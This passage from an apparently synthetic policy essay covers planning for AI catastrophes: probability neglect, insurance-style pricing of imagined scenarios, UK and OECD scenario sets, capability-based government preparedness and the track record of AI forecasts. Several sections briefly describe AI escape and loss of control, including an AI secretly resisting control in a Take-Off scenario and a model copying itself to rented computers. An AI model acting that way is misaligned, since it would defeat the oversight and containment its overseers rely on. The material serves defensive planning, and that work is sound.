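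He separates probability neglect from the **availability heuristic**, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. After an earthquake, more people buy earthquake insurance, and then the number falls as memories fade. These people have misjudged the probability, whereas someone who neglects probability has stopped considering it, so better statistics may not help. In some studies, people became more worried about a remote risk after discussing it, even when most of what they heard was reassuring. In another study, people given conflicting accounts of a danger by government and industry gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever side it came from. Americans often hear conflicting accounts of AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in September 2026 the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI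 wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

If vivid stories frighten people about equally at very different odds, a planner can't infer the odds from the fear. Neglecting probability can also make people too calm. In one study, 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. One person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will be harmed. This supports Clarke's complaint that people worry too little about some disasters.

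Despite their different labels, Sunstein and Clarke disagree mainly about how often information about the odds is good enough to use. Sunstein accepts that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities. He expects governments and experts to do better than that when they have such information, and Clarke does not want them to discard it. Banks may have usable records of AI-assisted fraud, but nobody has any for an AI that permanently escapes human control.

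### Disasters that have not happened yet

If frightening stories are poor evidence of how likely the events in them are, one solution is to have some people write the stories and others estimate the odds. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent institution where writers would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would estimate how likely and how expensive each catastrophe would be.

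They want to correct the **Lucretius problem**, the essayist Nassim Taleb's name for the habit of assuming that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. A dike builder makes this mistake if she treats the highest flood in her records as the highest possible.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Given enough time, events would reveal even the unimagined ones, but a writer who thinks of one can make planners aware of it before it happens.

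The US government already does something similar for terrorism. The law requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday at 11 a.m. It contains 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The estimates had to cover property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever taken place, but the scenario is specific enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers are in the affected area.

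In one of the paper's AI scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gains access to a laboratory, and contaminates New York subway trains carrying 5,000 people. Because the scenario has steps, readers can see where somebody might have stopped the attack. The AI company could have detected the request, and security agencies could then have checked laboratory supplies or warned the subway. A scenario described only as "AI helps a terrorist" would cover many more cases but be much less useful.

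The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent, however, because insurers mainly have to estimate losses, not how probable the Atlanta bomb is. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both, and the probability is harder to estimate. It also depends on how many of the scenario's details the estimate includes. A bomb on that corner at that hour is far less likely than a radioactive bomb somewhere in the United States this year, and a planner usually needs the probability of the broader event. The paper leaves open which details matter for such an estimate.

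### Adding imagined losses to observed ones

The paper's simplest model adds up the losses from catastrophes over a period of length *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The number of catastrophes in the period, *N(t)*, and the loss from each one, *Z*, are both random. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss from each is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. A fuller version adds a steady trend and small everyday fluctuations, but the proposed estimator deals only with the sudden large losses.

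An analyst who relies on history estimates λ by dividing the number of past events by the number of years. If there were no events in 20 years, her estimate is zero. Carpenter and colleagues instead add the observed and imagined catastrophes together:

estimated yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

Suppose AI-assisted cyber attacks have caused two serious losses a year of $50 million each, or $100 million a year. Writers then imagine an attack on the payments system, which underwriters expect once in a hundred years at a cost of $20 billion. This adds $200 million a year, raising the estimate of expected annual losses to $300 million.

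In the model, an analyst who never speculates formally might still notice a fraction π of the imagined risk. Her estimate of the yearly loss from imagined events then differs from the full estimate, λ × ξ, by (π − 1) × λ × ξ. With a full estimate of $200 million, an analyst who notices a quarter of the risk has an error of −0.75 × $200 million, so she underestimates the yearly loss by $150 million.

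Her estimate of how much losses vary would be even further off. If every loss of a given kind is the same size, the observed attacks alone give annual losses a standard deviation of about $71 million. Including the payments attack raises it to about $2 billion. An insurer deciding how much to hold in reserve would care more about this increase than about the change in the average.

These results follow largely from the assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the speculators' estimate, because nobody knows the true risk. They also assume that she can't estimate the imagined events better than the speculators can. Suppose the payments attack happens once in 10,000 years. It then adds only $2 million a year, so the true total is $102 million and the speculative estimate of $300 million is almost three times that. The analyst who noticed a quarter of the imagined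 risk would be much closer, at $150 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but assume that these cancel out on average. They have not shown that underwriters can judge unprecedented AI disasters accurately, and they suggest that the best way to find out is to try.

The mathematics suggests that speculation helps most at the start if people gradually become better at noticing dangers without a formal process. An agency should keep writing scenarios as long as the next one, including any protective measures it inspires, is worth more than it costs to write and price.

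### Keeping storytellers and underwriters apart

A writer who has spent a month on a nuclear war story may well overestimate the probability of such a war. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the underwriters to be independent, so that they can read a horrifying story sceptically and give it a very low probability. Some catastrophes would be "red line events", with an expected loss high enough for a regulator to ban or delay an AI system. Carpenter and colleagues are concerned about overreaction as well as complacency, since a badly inflated estimate could lead to a mistaken ban or delay. The risk is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset an inflated one.

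Using independent underwriters will not remove probability neglect, because they still have to read the stories. Their experience pricing risks should help, but Sunstein's students were not an ordinary sample either. An agency could test for this by giving half of the underwriters a dry summary of the same events and comparing the two groups' probabilities.

Other assumptions could matter more. In the model, catastrophes arrive independently and at a constant rate. Real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new technique, and a failed power grid can bring down the banks. Carpenter and colleagues expect that a modified model could handle this. A deliberate opponent is harder to account for, because criminals could read published scenarios for ideas, and a misaligned AI might avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. Some scenarios would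 therefore have to stay private, which would make it harder for planners to learn from each other.

The method also excludes slow-moving risks by design, so it would miss most of the gradual damage that worries Kasirzadeh. An institution that has priced 500 catastrophes may become overconfident about the ones it has not thought of.

### Films, news and slow harms

Fears can help planners define a worst case because they show which losses people would find unbearable. Tests of what an AI model can do and inspections of what might break in a society do not show this. Fears are a poor guide to which disasters could happen, however, because people tend to imagine what they have recently seen or heard.

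Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and thought other people related to it too. The news may also affect people's fears. Quinnipiac's September poll came after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, and 69 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent. But the September sample was 1,277 people, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

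Over longer periods, fear of AI has changed less than one would expect if it simply followed the headlines. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* had already appeared in May 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By September, after all the warnings, the figure was 53 percent.

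Some fears have grown quickly. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. News coverage may have caused the increase, or people may have watched employers stop hiring. Polls can't easily separate the two, and they can also exaggerate the influence of news because pollsters choose their questions from the same headlines. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos asked about political chaos caused by foreign rivals (77 percent were worried, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*), and a year later the questions were about extinction.

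The public does worry about slow harms, which weakens the objection that fears overlook them. In the YouGov survey, people were about twice as likely to be concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84 percent), privacy (83 percent) and children's development (79 percent) as about human extinction. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections. But choosing "misinformation" from a pollster's list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and few people would name a harm that depends on hidden dependencies, such as a hospital losing access to its records because a login service fails.

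Experts' lists have similar faults. British officials prepared for influenza, American planners concentrated on terrorism after September 2001, and AI developers mostly test for familiar categories such as weapons and cyber attacks. Carpenter and colleagues point out that expert testers are limited by the prompts they think of and the hazards they already expect, and admit that their own scenario writers would favour events that are easy to recall or that suit their specialities. They propose using varied teams and having outsiders examine how each team finds its scenarios.

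Experts and the public probably overlook different things, which is a practical reason to consult both. Theusch was thinking of his job when he pictured a train of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. An engineer who took that picture seriously might ask how many days of food the towns along the road would have if one bad software update stopped every truck at once.

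## Preparing for a spread of scenarios instead of one worst case

Some specialists in deep uncertainty advise against planning for a single worst case, because planners who do so may be unready for the others, however carefully they choose. Stockpiled food would help towns along Interstate 35 if every truck stopped, but it would not contain an engineered germ or an AI system that had copied itself out of a laboratory. These specialists recommend writing a varied set of scenarios and first funding preparations that would help in many of them, even if no single scenario is likely.

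### Influenza and terrorism

Supporters of this view often point to Britain before Covid-19. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, official assessments from 2005 consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of a pandemic at 3 percent in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. Officials took the risk seriously, but these figures were for influenza, and Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus.

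Several governments also used the same scenario. When Scottish officials wrote their own risk assessment in 2018, they mainly replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh government relied on the UK-wide assessment. Northern Ireland adapted it in 2009 and 2013, but did not produce its next version until July 2022, during the pandemic.

NHS Providers (2024), which represents English hospital trusts, summarises the inquiry's criticisms. The first is that planners relied too much on one scenario, and the second is that they prepared to deal with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. More scenarios would not automatically have corrected the second problem, because planners would still have concentrated on hospital beds and mortuaries if every scenario had assumed that nobody could stop the spread.

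In the mid-2000s, US officials used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what capabilities the country's emergency services needed, but the scenarios had little variety. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. If planners rank equipment by the number of scenarios in which it helps, something useful only against terrorists can score 12, while something useful only in other emergencies can score at most 3. The scenarios also stayed the same and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

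### How the British register ranks risks

Britain's current register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials estimate the likelihood of a reasonable worst case and place it in one of five bands, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for malicious risks, which can change faster. For example, an influenza pandemic with a 3 percent chance each year would have about a 14 percent chance over five years, which falls in the second-highest band. Officials also score impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels of outside experts then review the results.

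The UK government describes these bands in its 2026 guide without mentioning a minimum likelihood, so the old floor of 1 in 100,000 a year, which Mengesha and colleagues criticise, may no longer apply. But the lowest band is so broad that a risk at the old floor, with a 0.005 percent chance over five years, could share it with one almost 40 times as likely.

Their objection to the register's short horizon is stronger. A disaster that officials expected in seven years would add little to a five-year estimate. The government also had a 20-year national security assessment until 2019, when it merged this with its five-year assessment of domestic emergencies.

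Besides using the ranking, the government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as casualties and the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and response teams that can help whatever the cause. The Cabinet Office described the 2023 scenarios as a representative sample for this purpose, not a complete list. At each update, officials must also show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen sudden emergencies. Still, the 2026 guide defines one worst plausible version of each risk, two years after the inquiry recommended moving away from that approach.

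### Five futures from 32 combinations

Another part of the British government, the Government Office for Science, has written a set of AI futures without ranking them. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how it built its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team began with five uncertainties about 2030: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would relate to each other.

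For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team turned those into detailed stories.

The June 2026 update again has five scenarios. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

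| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences mostly keep up with attacks, and job losses are limited |
| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, and people still supervise most work |
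| Transformation Economy | The same | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and profits go mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race for an advantage, and an AI that secretly resists control runs critical systems |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. A planner who looked only at what the best AI could do would miss this difference.

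The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It assumes that the UK government does nothing new, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. A scheme to retrain office workers might be adequate in Slow Burn but far too small in Take-Off, while paper copies of essential hospital records might be useful in all five scenarios.

Departments can still reintroduce a forecast through their choice of which scenarios to use. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and tested its policies only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. That may prove right, but the exercise could not show what would happen if hospitals reorganised around AI capabilities that never arrived.

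### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler set of four scenarios, based on the speed of AI progress. For each scenario, it estimates the longest software task that an AI could complete about half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software task in mid-2030 |
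|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Keeps doubling at the current rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10 percent faster than the last | More than a month |

The trajectories have no assigned probabilities. The experts consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but all of them considered a wide range plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. Each trajectory also has two variants in which some abilities develop differently from others. In one variant, AI systems become creative and good at planning but remain poor at learning anything new after training.

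The UK's three levels of capability roughly match the OECD's upper three trajectories. The OECD also includes a plateau near 2025 levels, whereas even the UK's lowest level implies systems substantially better than those of 2026. But the UK scenarios cover more than capability. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* falls between the two in scope, with five scenarios that vary both the speed of progress and how many organisations control the best systems. Each scenario has two endings. In one ending of the slowest, people strip the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use it to overwhelm shops and local governments.

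The lower end of the OECD's range soon looked out of date. Its analysis used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, AI systems could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited by the Government Office for Science. Those tasks were three times as long as those in the "stalls" scenario for 2030. A broader plateau was still possible, because software tasks are a poor guide to less tidy kinds of work. But anyone using the OECD's software figures as a baseline would have needed to revise them in the month they were published.

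### What a government must be able to do

After developing scenarios, governments still have to decide what to buy, whom to train and which laws to pass. **Capability-based planning** starts with what a government must be able to do across many scenarios. "Capability" here means something a government can do, not an ability of an AI. Defence planners have long used this method, and Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* applies it to preventing hazards or reducing their impact. The British government also assesses 23 national response capabilities.

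Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented computers. Even without knowing when this might happen, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order a cloud company to shut the computers down. If it couldn't, the planners have found a gap in its legal powers.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this approach in a pilot published in August 2026. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. If several published scenarios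 fitted one combination, they used the most severe. The final library had 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed AI systems". The research team judged whether each capability passed three gates in a given scenario:

- **Applicable**: the scenario creates a need for it.
- **Deployable**: a competent government could improvise it in time.
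- **Necessary**: the response would fail without it, because nothing else could take its place.

They also rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government can combine these ratings according to its priorities.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it… |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
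| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies that rule. For example, if a capability helps without severe side effects in 14 of 28 scenarios, its no-regret score is 50 percent. Calculating the score does not require assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

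### Coordination first, containment for the worst

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two kinds of coordination, getting government institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest governments could therefore start on coordination before agreeing how much risk to accept. For example, they could name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators, both of which cost little.

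Part of this agreement between rules follows from how the team defined them. Anything that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm test also passes the no-regret test, and the worst-case rule is a stricter version of the load-bearing one. The decisive-only rule still produced a different result. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems was decisive in 32 percent, the highest share. So a government that followed the result most rules produced might mobilise its institutions but have no means of shutting down deployed AI systems.

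Loss-of-control scenarios looked hardest to prepare for. In some of them, 12 of the 13 capabilities were useful and had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of the 12 would fail. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. Biological scenarios depended on far fewer irreplaceable capabilities. Governments could also improvise more in biological and cyber crises, because they already have institutions for handling them.

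In the pilot, scenarios of global catastrophe required nine of the 13 capabilities. Scenarios that threatened human existence added only four, all of them forms of containment: cutting off computing power, AI models, deployed systems or infrastructure. If a full study found the same pattern, a government could treat planning for the worst case as a short addition to a broader plan.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are tentative. Only seven scenarios were severe enough for the worst-case rule, and rating the other 52 capabilities could change any of the rankings. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairings, each requiring several judgments and ideally several raters. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so each country would have to check what its own agencies can do.

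The scenarios lean towards rapid AI progress as well. When the team compared them with the Government Office for Science's five futures, every scenario could occur in at least two of the futures, but most could not occur in the one called Slow Burn. The pilot is therefore more useful for a government worried about fast progress than for one that also wants a plan for slow progress.

### Forecasts hidden in the axes

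Critics can object that a planner who avoids stating a forecast may still make one by choosing which uncertainties to vary. If the planner varies whether an AI has improved itself and fills in every combination, about half of the loss-of-control scenarios will include self-improvement, which is a strong assumption to someone who considers it very unlikely. The Government Office for Science also generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more widely, though it acknowledges that law, cost or distrust could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that it has not defined its two axes precisely.

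Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have chosen different questions and found different scenarios, but they argue that bias may be unavoidable and that declaring the questions in advance at least makes it visible. Anyone who distrusts the self-improvement question can replace it and repeat the exercise, which is harder with 15 scenarios that a committee picked by hand. But declaring the questions does not reveal which questions are missing. The pilot has no question about how quickly a crisis unfolds, for instance, although that could determine whether a government has time to improvise. The choice of questions matters a great deal, because the number of irreplaceable capabilities varied as much between scenarios of the same class as between classes.

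Scenario discovery, with its thousands of simulated futures, reduces the reliance on hand-picked stories, but analysts still choose what to vary.

A related objection is that leaving scenarios unweighted gives them equal weight. If a team adds seven more cyber scenarios to its library, cyber defences will rise in the rankings even though the world has not changed. Mengesha and colleagues also concede that equal weighting is "a stance and not neutrality", but they say explicit weights would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid. They keep the ratings separate from the decision rules, so a government that trusts its forecasts can add weights later.

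Planners can also test how much the scenario weights matter. Suppose a library has seven biological scenarios and 21 others. Vaccine factories help only in the seven biological scenarios, while a national cyber team helps in 14 of the others. If all scenarios are weighted equally, the cyber team helps in 50 percent of the total weight and the factories in 25 percent. The factories overtake it only if the biological scenarios together get more than 40 percent of the weight, with the rest split equally among the others. People who disagree about whether the biological share should be 10 or 30 percent can therefore still agree to fund the cyber team first.

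### Signposts and adaptive pathways

No government can afford every preparation at once, and some may never be needed. An **adaptive pathway** is a plan that lists a sequence of measures, the conditions in which each will stop being enough, and the options for what to do next. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method for designing these plans in 2013. A flood planner might raise a dike now, reserve land so the river can be widened later, and begin building a barrier only if the sea rises by a stated amount. Reserving the land is cheap and keeps the option of widening the river open.

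For AI, a government might first name a lead agency and agree on emergency procedures with cloud companies. It could then fund a permanent containment team if it reaches a signpost, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside computer without permission. Unlike a developer's capability threshold, a signpost need not concern what a model can do, and could instead be hospitals' growing dependence on one AI supplier. The Government Office for Science encourages departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit the scenarios and ratings at agreed signposts, but their method does not specify when to pay for each capability.

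A planner deciding when to start preparing has to allow for the time preparation takes. Suppose a containment team needs 18 months to set up and must be ready before AI systems can complete 600-hour software tasks. Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had been doubling every seven months. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in 18 months, so the government should start when systems reach 100 hours. But the Government Office for Science's figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling about every three months. The length would then grow nearly 60-fold in 18 months, so the government should start at about 10 hours, which AI systems had already passed by February 2026.

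## How well future AI capabilities can be forecast

Governments and AI developers both need to know roughly what AI systems will be able to do and when. For example, whether a government should already be setting up a containment team depends on whether the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months or every three. Developers need similar estimates when they plan backwards from the year they expect to reach a capability threshold. Enough forecasts have now come due to show how well people can predict this.

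### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were **superforecasters**, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

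| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of seeing all of them, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results were not independent, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about every test at once, so the four errors look more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

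The participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when even the superforecasters had expected 320,000.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not beat extending the trend either. This is weaker support for extending trends in AI than it may seem, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did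 not happen, and simple rules do well on both.

People who did well on the tournament's 38 short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than people who did badly. A planner therefore can't settle an argument about long-term risk by checking who has the best record so far. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

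### Mathematics ahead of schedule

The institute has since set up a standing panel, LEAP, that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports its first results, from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. One question was about the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent, and another quarter put it above 81 percent.

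On September 8, 2026, ten months after the paper came out, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents used several million dollars of computing over 88 hours and relied heavily on a strategy that two human mathematicians had developed. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step using several computer programs.

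The 60 percent forecast was consistent with the event happening before 2040, but the experts misjudged the timing. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20 percent, or about 4 percent for the first year if spread evenly over five years.

Other forecasters were also late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38 percent in November 2025. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question was strict, requiring an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In August, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that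 the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. After the proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that forecasters had still expected it in 2035 one week before (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

One small play-money market, Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*, did better. In July 2025 it showed a 55 percent chance that AI would first solve one of the problems between 2025 and 2029, but nothing at the time indicated that it was more reliable than other forecasts.

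The LEAP panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030. By the end of 2025 the best score was already 40.7 percent, up from 2 percent about a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### Forecasts one year ahead

People have forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many early in AI careers, answered a survey about the year ahead. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts for five benchmarks, or standard tests, with the best scores by year's end.

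| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

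These forecasts were good, except for Cybench. They were also somewhat easier to make than they look in the table, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent, and about two-thirds of the participants answered after the announcement. Even so, a rise from 24 to 40 percent in a year was far from certain, and the median forecast was almost exactly right.

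The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace most workers, if one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of how well AI does real work.

The best-known trend is METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time doubles every seven months. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, reports that a lecturer at the center extended this trend in 2025 and predicted that AI would have an even chance of completing a full day's work in early 2027. By February 2026, AI systems could already complete 12-hour software tasks half the time.

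The doubling had already sped up by then. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites growth from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies a doubling time of less than four and a half months.

So the trend has been regular in that task lengths have kept growing exponentially without a long pause, but the rate has not stayed the same. Someone who simply extended the old line would have been about a year late. That is still a smaller error than the LEAP experts made on a comparable question. Late in 2025 they predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's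 GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. (One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five.)

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a stricter METR measure, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

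Trends in computing power give planners a firmer basis for forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's April 2026 review of the field, counts them among the inputs that help prediction, because they follow from hardware economics and investments companies have already made. The link between computing power and capabilities is less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that capabilities improved in 2025 largely without bigger training runs, as developers found better ways to train models to reason.

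### From a smooth curve to a single ability

Planners usually need to know when AI will be able to do a particular dangerous thing rather than what its average test score will be, and the 2025 survey shows how different these questions are. Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during the year. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons went from "medium" to "high", though the median participant had given this only a 30 percent chance.

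Many participants argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also earn the "high" rating by helping someone with basic training make a known kind of weapon, and participants underestimated models' ability to do this. Essentially the same people who predicted the FrontierMath score to within a percentage point thought the change to a "high" rating was unlikely.

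Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and an AI has the same independent chance of completing each one.

| Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

While the AI's score on a test of single steps rises by nine points, the attack goes from usually failing to usually working. To predict when that will happen, a planner would need to know how many steps the attack has, how hard each one is and whether a person can help with the hardest, none of which the test measures.

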